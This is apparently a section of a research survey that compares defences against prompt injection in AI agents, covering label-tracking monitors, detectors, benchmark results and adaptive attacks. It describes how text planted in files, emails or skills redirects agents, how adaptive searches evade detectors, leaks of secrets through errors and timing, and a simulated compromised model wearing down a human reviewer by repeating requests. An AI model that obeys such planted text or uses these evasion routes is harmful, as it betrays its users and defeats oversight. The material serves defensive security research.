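5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short Python function that receives the tool, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

For the quarterly report, the planning model might write this program:

```
files  = search_files("quarterly report")
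report = open_file(files[0].id)
alice  = find_in_directory("Alice")
send_email(to=alice.address, attachment=report)
```

The planted sentence ends up in the variable `report`, and neither model reads it. The program contains only one email, so step 5 never happens. An attacker might still influence which file comes first in the search results, but the check on permitted readers means Alice can receive only a file she was already allowed to open.

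Separating the two models does not by itself protect an email whose recipient comes from a document. To email the project lead, the program would use the quarantined model to extract an address from the planning document. Text planted there could not add a line to the program, but it could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. That address would be labelled "untrusted", so a policy requiring a trusted recipient would stop the email.

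The same policy also stops legitimate work. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a program finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and tries to send him a message about a meeting. A rule that requires a trusted recipient blocks the message even if the address is Bob's. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL asks the user to approve the action in such cases.

Narisetty and colleagues also give CaMeL's main results. With OpenAI's o3 as the model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. No attack covered by its threat model succeeded.

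Nikolaou and colleagues later ran CaMeL on all 97 tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. It completed 49 tasks and blocked 26, and in the other 22 the program ran but did not do what the user wanted. With this model, the policies reduced task completion by considerably more than the seven-point gap in the original results would suggest.

### What CaMeL's policy checks add

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, measured the effect of the policies by running CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking suite with the policy checks off and then on. They also compared CaMeL with Randori, their own agent. The utility figures below are for runs without attacks.

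| System | Utility, GPT-5.2 | Utility, MiMo-v2.5 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
| Randori | 75.0% | 64.6% | 2 of 864 |
| Randori without endorsement | – | 54.2% | 0 of 432 |

With the checks off, some injections got through. With them on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only six of the 16 tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues found the same completion rate on these tasks with a different model. Garby and colleagues cite a similar drop in TypeGuard, another system that enforces rules on information flow. It completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and eight with them on.

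Very few attacks succeeded even without the policy checks. In 97 of the 144 banking cases, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a program written for the user's task, so writing the program before reading anything is normally enough to stop it. It was not enough when the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The planning model wrote a loop that turned whatever the file said into tool calls, so the file's author could choose the calls.

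In this test, the policy checks therefore added little protection and had a large drawback. But the attacks were static, and an attacker who knew the design would concentrate on the other 47 cases, where the program already contains a call that the attack can use.

### Randori's practice runs and endorsements

Garby and colleagues built Randori in LLMbda, a small programming language they designed for agents. Like CaMeL, Randori has a planning model that writes a program. Its label checks are always on, and it uses two techniques to block fewer tasks.

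The first deals with programs that crash. The planning model needs the error message to fix the program, but the message may contain untrusted data, and reading it would make every later version of the program untrusted too. CaMeL censors the error messages and retries from outside the interpreter that tracks the labels. Randori instead lets the model test its program on an invented bank account and files. All of this invented data is trusted, so the model can revise the program freely, and only the finished version runs on real data.

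The second device is *endorsement*, an explicit instruction in the program to treat a particular untrusted value as trusted. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the program can endorse the account number from that file. The planning model writes the endorsements before it reads any outside data, so planted text cannot lead it to add one. A reviewer can also find each endorsement in the program.

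Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its checks, but the test had only 16 tasks, so the margins of error are around 20 percentage points. Without endorsement, Randori's utility fell from 75% to 62.5% with the model Qwen3.7-plus, and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5.

Both successful attacks on Randori came from one case, in which the user asks the agent to make the payment described in a file and the attacker has replaced the file's contents. The program had endorsed the file, so the file's label no longer protected against the attack. With endorsement switched off, Randori blocked the attack, but it could not have paid a genuine bill either. Endorsement by a planning model is thus a judgement about which documents the user would accept as a source, and like a permission, it can be too broad.

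### FIDES

CaMeL suits tasks that a model can plan from the request alone. FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses one tool call at a time, but it hides data that would make the prompt's label more restrictive. When a tool returns a list of emails, FIDES might leave the trusted dates visible and replace each untrusted subject and body with a variable name. The model can pass these variables to other tools without seeing their contents.

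If the model needs information from a hidden value, it can ask an isolated model with no tools and restrict the form of the answer. For example, before adding a meeting to the calendar, it can ask whether an email contains a meeting request and allow only yes or no. That answer carries at most one bit, and a choice from n options carries at most log₂ n bits. A policy can therefore let the agent act on such an answer even though it came from untrusted text. An attacker can still make the answer wrong, but can't fit an instruction into it.

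In the quarterly-report example, the agent could ask which of five search results is the right one and receive a number from one to five. An attacker could influence that choice, but the number would carry only about 2.3 bits of information, too little to specify a new recipient.

When a call breaks the policy, FIDES refuses it without asking the user and tells the model, which can then try something else. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there are no attacks, with GPT-4o as the model.

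| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, checks on labels | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, checks on labels | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text recovered part of the loss in three of the suites. In the travel suite it increased the loss, because the policy already allowed most of that suite's tools to run on untrusted data and GPT-4o often misused the variables. Switching to OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's result in that suite from 41% to 68%.

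After Costa and colleagues removed cases that AgentDojo had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES when both ran without checks. The 21 succeeded because nothing prevented the model from opening a hidden variable and obeying the instructions in it. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent. The labels in this test were unusually good because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that at least one AgentDojo attack uses. They also left out the restricted answers, which they found unnecessary for most of the benchmark's tasks, so the results do not show how safe those answers are.

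### RTBAS

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is based on the observation that a model's next call usually depends on only part of what it has read. The system divides the conversation into regions, such as a message or one field of a tool result, and labels each one. Before the model writes its next message, a *screener* picks out the regions relevant to that message. RTBAS combines their labels, then masks every region whose label is more restrictive than this combined label. The model writes its next call from what remains, and the call takes the combined label.

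For the email to Alice, the screener has to select the user's request, the directory entry and the file identifier. The identifier is untrusted, so their combined label is also untrusted. The report has the same label as the identifier, so RTBAS does not mask it, and the model can still read the planted sentence. The call to email Alice is now untrusted, which breaks the policy, so RTBAS asks the user to confirm it. If the file store's identifiers counted as trusted, because outsiders could not set them, RTBAS would mask the report and send the email without asking.

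Zhong and colleagues tried two screeners. One is a language model that reads the conversation and lists the relevant regions. The other is a small classifier that uses *attention scores*, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output. Both can make mistakes, but masking limits the harm. If the screener overlooks a region, the model may have to work without it and the agent may fail at the task, but the masked region cannot affect the call. If the screener selects a hostile region, the combined label becomes untrusted.

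RTBAS asks the user to confirm any call whose label breaks the policy. In a separate test of 37 tasks involving private data, RTBAS with the language-model screener asked for unnecessary confirmation in 8% of cases, compared with 30% for a system that asked about every call.

The AgentDojo tests had no user to ask, so RTBAS skipped these calls. It stopped every attack that violated its policy and lost less than 2% of utility under attack. Without attacks, the loss was 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention-based one. On the Slack tasks, many of which involve acting on a website's contents, utility fell to 22% and 33% respectively. On the banking tasks, the average time per task rose from 4.4 seconds to between 8.7 and 9.7.

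### PACE

CaMeL, FIDES and RTBAS all control what the planning model reads. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses deployments where this is impossible because the untrusted text includes the tool descriptions or the agent's installed skills. It lets the model read everything and examines each call just before it runs.

PACE makes two separate checks. One uses a graph of the run, which records where each value came from and which tools have used it. PACE matches the proposed call's arguments to values already in the graph and looks for a path from an untrusted source, or from protected data, to an unsafe effect. If it finds one, it looks for the least disruptive way to cut the path, which usually means blocking the call. The other check compares the call's concrete effects with permissions derived from the user's request, regardless of the path.

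Li and colleagues tested each check separately on a sample that included cases from AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 37.4% of the time without a defence and never with either check. But the path check cut utility from 76.8% to 13.6%, while the authority check left it at 64.6%. The path check reduced utility so much because legitimate calls also use values from untrusted sources, such as the file identifier in the quarterly-report example.

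For this reason, the version of PACE used in the experiments can restore a call that the path check has blocked if the authority check accepts it. On the full AgentDojo benchmark, this version kept utility within about three percentage points of the undefended agent. The most successful group of attacks succeeded 0%, 5.1% or 8.1% of the time, depending on the model. Li and colleagues also ran an adaptive search on 30 cases where the attacker wanted something outside the user's authority. The search succeeded in 21 cases without a defence and in none against PACE. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11%, and the search made at most 50 attempts per case.

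The same experiments also tested CaMeL, and the results conflict with those of Garby and colleagues. The most successful group of attacks against CaMeL succeeded 0.3%, 28.1% or 36.1% of the time, depending on the model. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because AgentDojo sometimes counts an attack as successful even when a policy blocked the call, as Costa and colleagues found by checking such cases by hand. The two studies also used different models, and Garby and colleagues ran only the banking suite. Still, a difference this large means CaMeL's near-perfect record depends on the set-up.

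The four systems compare as follows:

| System | What it labels or tracks | How it handles untrusted text | When a call breaks the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Every variable in a program | The planning model never reads it | Stops the call; the user can approve it |
| FIDES | Messages, result fields and variables | Hides it in variables | Refuses and tells the model |
| RTBAS | Regions of the conversation | Masks it unless the next call needs untrusted data | Asks the user |
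| PACE | Values, tools and resources in a graph | Lets the model read it | Blocks or repairs the call |

### When everything becomes untrusted

Labels can only become more restrictive as a program combines data, so over a long task a single untrusted item can affect the label of nearly everything that follows. Security researchers call this *label creep*. A monitor that blocks most actions because of label creep is safe but not very useful, and asking the user each time instead trains people to click "approve".

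Giving sensitive tools to separate agents can slow label creep, because the agent that can send money does not also read web pages. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that this can reduce the loss of utility. Finer labels also help. If an email's sender and body have different labels, the agent can use the sender's address without taking on the body's label. But the model still reads its context as one stream of tokens, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how to choose which parts to label separately as an unsolved problem. It also suggests that a digital signature could justify a less restrictive label, for instance on documentation from a known developer.

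Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced a call and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) describes a method that removed half of the unnecessary labels in a replay of a small agent's tool calls, but missed a real influence in 3.9% of runs. None of the 34 attack calls in the replay got past a policy modelled on FIDES. RTBAS hides any text with a more restrictive label than the one it gives the call. When a monitor instead drops labels based on an estimate, the model has already read the text, so the monitor relies on the estimate being right and gives up some of the certainty that labels were meant to provide.

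### Information that escapes the labels

Labels follow data from one value to the next, but a program's actions can also reveal information. In the earlier salary file example, the agent books a meeting at a time that depends on the salaries. The booking has no confidential label because it contains nothing from the file, but its time still reveals something about the salaries. This is an *implicit flow*, in which a secret determines which action the agent takes.

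A monitor can track such flows by giving every action inside an "if" the label of the condition. The booking would then carry the salary file's label, and the monitor would stop the agent from sending it to anyone not allowed to read that file. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that applies this rule, including to loops, where the number of repetitions may depend on a secret. Costa and colleagues decided against this rule for FIDES because it would block nearly every outside action after the agent had read anything secret.

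CaMeL tracks some implicit flows, but Garby and colleagues found that it misses others because it updates a variable's label only when the program changes that variable. If a secret causes the program to skip the change, the old value reveals something about the secret but keeps its public label. Researchers have known about this problem since the 1970s. LLMbda deals with a similar case, in which a secret decides whether the model receives another message in a public conversation. It stops any such run, because the conversation's label would otherwise reveal the secret.

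Errors can also leak secrets. If a program fails only when a secret has a certain value, anyone who can observe the failure learns one bit. CaMeL's retry loop runs outside the label tracking and can repeat this process, revealing more bits. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so 14 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers demonstrated one leak through errors and another through indirect dependence, and stated that the system is vulnerable to such side channels.

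The time an agent takes can also depend on a secret. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends running tool calls in a fixed order and at fixed intervals, removing precise clocks from untrusted code, and returning errors as ordinary results so that success and failure take the same path. These measures make the agent slower and more rigid, and matter mainly when an attacker can watch the agent repeatedly.

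### What the formal guarantees cover

Some of these systems come with mathematical proofs, but the proofs concern different properties. The standard goal is *noninterference*. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are two starting states that differ only in data a given observer may not see. Noninterference requires that the observer cannot tell the results apart:

s₁ ~ s₂ ⇒ result(s₁) ~ result(s₂)

where ~ means "looks the same to this observer". The same definition works for integrity. If two runs differ only in untrusted text, every output with a trusted label must be the same in both.

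FIDES guarantees a weaker property called *explicit secrecy*. It prevents the agent from copying secret data directly into a place where the attacker can read it, but it allows implicit flows and ignores timing. The proof also assumes that the language model always produces the same output for the same prompt.

Garby and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for every program written in LLMbda, including programs that a model generates during the run. Since models give varying answers, the theorem compares the probabilities of different results. It allows a secret to affect whether a run finishes at all, but limits how much an observer can learn in this way. If d₁ and d₂ are the probabilities that the two runs fail to finish, including because a check stops them, then:

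difference between the visible results ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

If 2% of runs fail to finish when the secret has one value and 4% when it has another, the probability of any visible result can differ by at most three percentage points between the two. A separate theorem shows that a program that wrongly endorses untrusted data can weaken protection against the attacker's influence, but cannot use the endorsement to leak secrets. Garby and colleagues checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, and the theorems describe the same interpreter code that runs the agent.

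PACE's guarantee is narrower. It applies to a strict configuration in which the final call satisfies both checks, but the experiments used the version that can restore blocked calls. The guarantee also covers only the flows that PACE's graph represents. If the model paraphrases a secret, or a tool makes a hidden call, the graph may contain no path to cut.

These guarantees all assume that the labels are correct. In one RTBAS test case, text written by the user, and therefore labelled trusted, appeared to contain an injection, and the system did not track it. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Tools also have to respect the labels. Zhong and colleagues give the example of one tool that may send private messages and another that returns sent messages as public data. An agent could use the two tools to relabel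 private information as public without breaking a rule at either call.

The proofs also do not establish that the agent does what the user wanted. An attacker who can edit an email may still make a quarantined model produce an empty or misleading summary of it. The summary keeps its untrusted label, and if the policy allows untrusted text in the body of a message, the monitor will let the agent send it.

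## What happens when both approaches face the same attacks?

Most studies so far have tested only one kind of defence, each with its own models, tasks and attacks. If 10% of attacks get past a detector in one paper and 2% get past a monitor in another, the second paper may have used easier attacks. A few studies run detectors and monitors on the same cases. Monitors usually do better in these studies, though not on every model. However, hardly any of the attacks were adapted to the monitor.

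### Nine set-ups on two small models

For *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar wrote 13 office and industrial tasks for an agent with 12 simulated tools. Five of the tools read material such as files and email, and may return planted text. The other seven send email, delete files, run commands or change a machine's target value. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-1.5B or Qwen2.5-7B, open models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. They tested each defence on each model with 156 attacks and 78 attack-free runs. Separate scoring code compared every action that took effect with what the user had authorised.

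Three of the defences work on text. The first adds a warning to the prompt, the second also marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart, and the third combines the marking with a detector that uses the same model as the agent. The other four are monitors of increasing strictness. The least strict has only a list of permitted tools. The next two check the arguments of each call, one with simple rules and the other with rules hardened against evasion. The strictest grants permissions for a single task and blocks outgoing data once the agent has read anything confidential.

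| Defence | Attack succeeds, 1.5B | Tasks completed, 1.5B | Attack succeeds, 7B | Tasks completed, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 50% | 86% | 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 59% | 55% | 100% |
| Warning and marked text | 42% | 54% | 40% | 100% |
| Marked text and detector | 10% | 37% | 0% | 100% |
| List of tools | 42% | 78% | 67% | 99% |
| Simple argument checks | 10% | 73% | 21% | 100% |
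| Hardened argument checks | 9% | 68% | 22% | 95% |
| Permissions for one task | 1% | 71% | 8% | 99% |
| Permissions, marked text and detector | 0% | 44% | 0% | 100% |

With the strongest monitor in place, the smaller model proposed the attacker's call in 64% of episodes, but only 1.3% of attacks succeeded. The larger model proposed it in 84% of episodes, and 7.7% of attacks succeeded. Attacks usually failed even though the planted text usually deceived the model, as expected from the argument for checking authority.

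All the attacks that got past this monitor came from one task, in which the user asks for a report on a pressure reading and the planted text makes the agent write something false in it. The user had authorised the report, and the monitor had no rule about whether its contents were true. With the larger model, the attack worked in all 12 episodes of this task.

On the larger model, however, combining marked text with a detector worked better than the monitor. The combination stopped all 156 attacks, including the false report, and the agent still completed every harmless task. On the smaller model, 10% of attacks succeeded against the same combination, and the agent completed only 37% of its tasks. This is probably because a 1.5-billion-parameter model is a poor detector. The monitor helped the smaller model with its work, because without a monitor the model took unauthorised actions in 40%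 of the attack-free runs.

The test setup inflated both of the best results. The attacks were static, so none were adapted to evade the detector. The monitor's permissions were identical to the list that the scoring code used to decide what the user had authorised, and Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains its low failure rate. A real monitor has to work out those permissions from the user's request and may get them wrong.

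### When the attacker varies the arguments

The simple and hardened argument checks look equally good in the table. Aljumaily and colleagues also tested the monitors without a model, on 33 harmful calls that would have worked if unblocked. Many contained a forbidden value written in an unusual form.

| Monitor | Harmful calls allowed, of 33 |
|---|---|
| List of tools | 27 |
| Simple argument checks | 18 |
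| Hardened argument checks | 6 |
| Permissions for one task | 1 |

The hardened checks blocked 12 more of the calls than the simple checks did. This difference did not appear in the runs with real models because the models generally proposed the attacker's value in its ordinary form. A benchmark of fixed attacks can therefore give a carelessly written monitor the same score as a carefully written one.

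### Results from the simulation

Aljumaily and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker and a human reviewer only in simulation, using real code for the tools and monitors but formulas for how the model, the attacker and the reviewer behave.

The simulated attacker has up to 25 attempts, and each failure is assumed to weaken the text-based defences. Under that assumption, the attacker succeeds in every campaign against all the text-based defences, including the detector, but in only 8% of campaigns against the strongest monitor. If the model obeys every planted instruction and tries every available attack, the attacker succeeds in 23% of campaigns against that monitor. The attacks that still succeed place a false statement in a permitted report or a malicious link in a permitted email. The study rates these as minor because its severity scale is based on the tool and ignores the content, although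 a false pressure reading could be serious in a refinery.

The 100% figure for detectors follows almost directly from the assumption that they weaken with each attempt, and the researchers' measurements give reason to doubt that assumption. They expected six types of attack to be progressively more effective, but the success rates on the smaller model were 4%, 21%, 50%, 4%, 0% and 4%. They also used the real runs to calculate how often an attacker would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts. Against marked text and a detector, the rate was 38% on the smaller model and zero on the larger one. These calculations leave out an attacker who learns from failure, so they do not show that the detector is safe either.

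The simulated reviewer starts by catching 90% of unauthorised calls and misses more as requests accumulate. With no monitor, a fully compromised model obtains approval for a severe action in every run by repeating its request. Even if the reviewer's accuracy does not decline, this happens in 93% of runs. Limiting the agent to one request per task reduces the rate to 17%. With the strongest monitor, adding a reviewer who checks actions taken after the agent has read untrusted text cuts the rate of successful attacks from 23% to 9%. Nobody measured how real reviewers behave, so these percentages illustrate why a reviewer alone may be a weak defence but cannot be used to predict how often one would fail.

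### AIRGuard, ARGUS and MELON

Qin and colleagues tested larger commercial models. Their monitor, AIRGuard, handles a proposed call in five steps:

1. It translates the call into a type of action, a target and an expected effect, and identifies the document or tool result that seems to have prompted it.
2. It checks whether the current task's authority covers that action and target, and looks up how far it trusts the target and the source.
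3. If the action is sensitive, it estimates the risk by considering whether the task needs the effect and whether the action resembles a known attack.
4. It chooses a response: allow the call, allow and log it, ask the user, inspect it, run it in isolation, quarantine it or block it.
5. It records the step, and becomes stricter if the recent steps form a suspicious pattern, such as reading a secret and then contacting an outside server.

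The AIRGuard paper compares AIRGuard with MELON, the detector that runs the agent a second time without the user's request, and with ARGUS, another 2026 system. ARGUS checks whether trustworthy evidence supports each of the agent's decisions, whereas AIRGuard checks whether the user or a policy has authorised them.

The comparison used two benchmarks. AgentTrap has 91 attacks, mostly hidden in skills and helper files, and 50 harmless tasks. DTAP-150 has 50 direct attacks, 50 indirect attacks and 50 harmless tasks, covering coding, file management, finance, law and telecommunications. Each cell in the table below gives the attack success rate, followed by the share of harmless tasks completed.

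| Benchmark and defence | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.3-codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap, none | 20.9% / 88% | 36.3% / 88% | 13.2% / 94% | 63.7% / 94% |
| AgentTrap, MELON | 11.0% / 86% | 25.3% / 92% | 18.7% / 96% | 26.4% / 94% |
| AgentTrap, ARGUS | 3.3% / 82% | 5.5% / 88% | 22.0% / 92% | 25.3% / 92% |
| AgentTrap, AIRGuard | 3.3% / 84% | 5.5% / 84% | 8.8% / 90% | 9.9% / 94% |
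| DTAP-150, none | 18% / 94% | 7% / 90% | 22% / 86% | 27% / 90% |
| DTAP-150, MELON | 5% / 42% | 7% / 42% | 5% / 52% | 6% / 50% |
| DTAP-150, ARGUS | 4% / 52% | 1% / 56% | 7% / 60% | 4% / 60% |
| DTAP-150, AIRGuard | 6% / 76% | 1% / 72% | 4% / 75% | 3% / 78% |

On AgentTrap, AIRGuard stopped more attacks than MELON with every model. It equalled ARGUS with the two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, and stopped many more attacks than ARGUS with the two GPT models. With GPT-5.4-mini, five more of the 91 attacks succeeded against MELON than against the agent with no defence, and eight more succeeded against ARGUS. AIRGuard reduced the number of successful attacks with that model from 12 to eight. These GPT-5.4-mini differences are small, so chance may explain some of them.

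On DTAP-150, AIRGuard, ARGUS and MELON stopped similar numbers of attacks, but the agent completed more harmless tasks behind AIRGuard. With Haiku, it completed 76% of them behind AIRGuard, 52% behind ARGUS and 42% behind MELON. Even AIRGuard lowered the completion rate by 18 percentage points, from 94% with no defence.

AIRGuard's developers ran these comparisons themselves, and some details suggest treating small differences with caution. In one AgentTrap case, the ARGUS run is labelled a successful attack even though the agent called no tools and apparently refused the task. Some utility figures do not correspond to a whole number of tasks; 75% of 50 tasks, for example, is 37.5.

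AIRGuard also stopped some attacks by blocking ordinary work. In the supplier-ranking attack, it refused the agent's first request, to read the supplier file. The agent read most of the other documents but never produced the misleading ranking. That counts as a success for the monitor, although the user presumably wanted the agent to read the file.

### The same policy as a prompt

Qin and colleagues also tried placing AIRGuard's policy in the agent's prompt without enforcing it. On DTAP-150 with GPT-5.4-mini, this reduced attack success from 22% to 17% and left utility at 86%. The full monitor reduced attack success to 4% and utility to 75%. With only 100 attacks, the five-point drop from the prompt could be chance, but the 18-point drop from the full monitor is too large for that. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of enforcement, because the full system also labels sources,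 estimates risks and keeps a record of earlier steps.

A policy in the prompt can be much more effective than this. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work through a computer's command line, on cases chosen because attacks often succeeded. Explicit instructions to ignore injected text cut the average attack success rate across five models from 58% to 14%. Two classifiers, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, reduced it only to 44%, but they were built to screen chat conversations, not to find instructions in files. In the tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, a warning in the prompt lowered attack success by one percentage point on one model and 31 on the other, so the benefit of such a warning is hard to predict without testing it on the model in question. All of these attacks were static.

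### The attacks that AIRGuard missed

Qin and colleagues examined every AgentTrap attack that succeeded against the three defences with the two GPT models. With GPT-5.4-mini, eight attacks got past AIRGuard, five of them because it failed to detect the danger and let the decisive action run. With GPT-5.3-codex, nine got past, six for the same reason.

Most of the remaining failures were therefore failures of detection, even though the system was designed for enforcement. A permission can establish that the agent may run a script, but AIRGuard has to assess the script's contents to determine whether it is safe. An attacker who wrote the script can rewrite it until AIRGuard gets this wrong. Qin and colleagues conclude that improving how AIRGuard assesses risk at the moment of action matters more than intercepting more calls. None of the attacks they tested was adapted to AIRGuard, so an attacker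 who targeted this assessment might succeed considerably more often than the table shows.

The other systems failed in different ways. MELON did not detect most of the attacks that beat it, 12 of 17 with one model and 17 of 24 with the other. ARGUS intervened in 22 of its 43 failures, but the attack then succeeded by another route, so stopping one call is not enough if the agent can reach the same result with the next one.

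### What a perfect benchmark score shows

*Indirect Prompt Injections*, an October 2025 study, illustrates how little a score of zero may mean. It describes a defence called the Sanitizer, a language model that rewrites each tool result to leave out anything resembling an injected instruction. The Sanitizer checks no permissions, so it belongs with the detectors. With GPT-4o as the agent, it gave these results on four benchmarks:

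| Benchmark | Attack succeeds, no defence | Attack succeeds, Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0.0% |
| ASB | 68.8% | 16.3% |
| InjecAgent | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| τ-bench, with added attacks | 56.1% | 0.0% |

In attack-free runs on AgentDojo, the agent completed 74% of its tasks with the Sanitizer and 83% with no defence. The study lists 54% for CaMeL, which, like the Sanitizer, stopped every attack. Taken at face value, these figures would make detection the better approach, since it was equally secure and let the agent complete more tasks.

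The researchers then tried harder attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. They began with the benchmark's own attack, moved on to more deceptive wording where that failed, and finally used an automated search that used knowledge of the defence. Over these three stages, the cumulative share of cases in which an attack succeeded rose from 0% to 12.5% to 30% against the Sanitizer, and from 8% to 72% to 75.5% against PromptArmor, the detector that deletes injected passages. PromptArmor's own developers had reported that it withstood adaptive attacks. The Sanitizer's 30% may also be an underestimate, because its own developers ran this test. They did not include CaMeL or any other monitor, so the results don't show how enforcement would have fared.

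High scores can also come from faults in the benchmark. ASB adds the attacker's tools to the agent's options even if the agent did not choose them, and counts any use of them as a successful attack. Without this forced addition, the attack success rate against an undefended agent fell from about 74% to 9%. Progent, the monitor that checks calls against symbolic rules, started from an undefended rate of 70% on ASB, so much of the attack success it prevented may have been an effect of the benchmark. ASB's measure of utility is also flawed, because an agent can get full marks by calling every tool it has.

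Even when a defence has only a few recorded failures, some can be scoring errors. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains that one of the two attacks counted as successful in CaMeL's original evaluation came from an agent quoting hotel reviews word for word, including the text that AgentDojo's code looks for.

A monitor can also reduce attack success to zero because its designers knew the attacks in advance. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran an agent on a real server with working email, chat and cryptocurrency accounts. With GPT-5.3-Codex, 27.2% of their 169 attacks succeeded. They then added a filter for suspicious text and a tool-call monitor with seven rules written for the resources the attacks targeted, and attack success fell to zero. On a separate set of harmless work, the monitor interrupted only nine of 899 calls, but its custom rules did not cover many of the tools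 involved. They report the filter and monitor together, so their main result does not show how much each contributed, and they caution against reading it as evidence of general protection.

Scores from one agent may not carry over to another. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple harness that lets the agent run one command at a time, and replayed them in Claude Code and Codex with the same models and tasks. Only 102 of 456 worked again.

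### One adaptive attack on Progent

Narisetty and colleagues tested whether a monitor would hold up against an attacker who knew how it worked. They work for LaunchSafe, a security company that builds products on this kind of enforcement. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, which also generated Progent's policies. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites, paired each task with every attacker goal in its suite, and ran each pair three times.

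Progent's rules are deterministic, but a language model proposes changes to them as the agent reads. The adaptive attack tried to get that model to add permission for a harmful action by presenting the action as a legitimate part of the task.

| Suite | Attack succeeds, no defence | Static attack on Progent | Adaptive attack on Progent | Utility under attack, no defence | Utility, Progent and adaptive attack |
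|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.0% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 19.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 27.1% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 25.8% |

Progent cut the average attack success rate to about a sixth of its original level, and the adaptive attack did not raise it. These results agree with the developers' own adaptive tests with GPT-4o, in which about 0.5% to 4.2% of attacks succeeded. With Progent, the agent also made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

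This is weak evidence that Progent is robust, mainly because the adaptive attack was weak. It did worse than the static attack on the Slack tasks. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the wording meant to reassure the policy-updating model also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. They did not test the adaptive attack on an undefended agent, which would have shown whether it could persuade the agent at all. An attacker could also use whichever attack works better in each suite, which gives an average success rate of 4.8%, slightly above the static result.

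The test was also small. The Slack suite has only about 40 cases, so the fall from 10.8% to 4.2% means roughly two successful attacks per run instead of four. The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same cases with the model's randomness turned off, so they show that the measurement is repeatable but not that the result would hold for other tasks. The office suite can't be used to compare security, because the attacks there failed against the small model even with no defence. In that suite, Progent halved the number of tasks completed and prevented no attacks.

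The researchers themselves describe the result as one data point that is consistent with monitors being harder to attack than detectors but does not establish that they are.

### The same search against ten defences

AutoDojo is a better test because it runs the same automated search against detectors and monitors. Ma and colleagues gave the search six rounds for each attacker goal, with one new text per round. The table shows results for eight of the ten defences on 389 AgentDojo cases, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The utility figures are from runs without attacks.

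| Defence | Type | Utility | Static attack succeeds | Adapted attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Detector | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Enforcement | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Enforcement with a detector | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
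| CaMeL | Enforcement | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | Enforcement | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

The search made little difference to Progent, CaMeL or ROPE, a monitor that blocks a call if a sensitive argument came from untrusted content. It at least doubled the attack success rate against every detector except PromptGuard, which had barely stopped the static attack. DRIFT checks each call against a plan based on the user's request, but it also uses a language model to judge whether text the agent reads conflicts with the task. The search more than doubled the attack success rate against DRIFT, and Ma and colleagues attribute the increase to this detector.

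The difference was greatest when the user left the choice of action to a document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. In these cases, the adapted attacks succeeded 54% of the time against PIGuard and 8% against Progent. There were only 24 such cases, and with another model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the attacks succeeded 21% of the time against Progent.

Models that resist injection well blocked most attacks even with no defence, so the two approaches could differ only slightly. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% of the adapted attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.8% with PIGuard and 0.5% with Progent.

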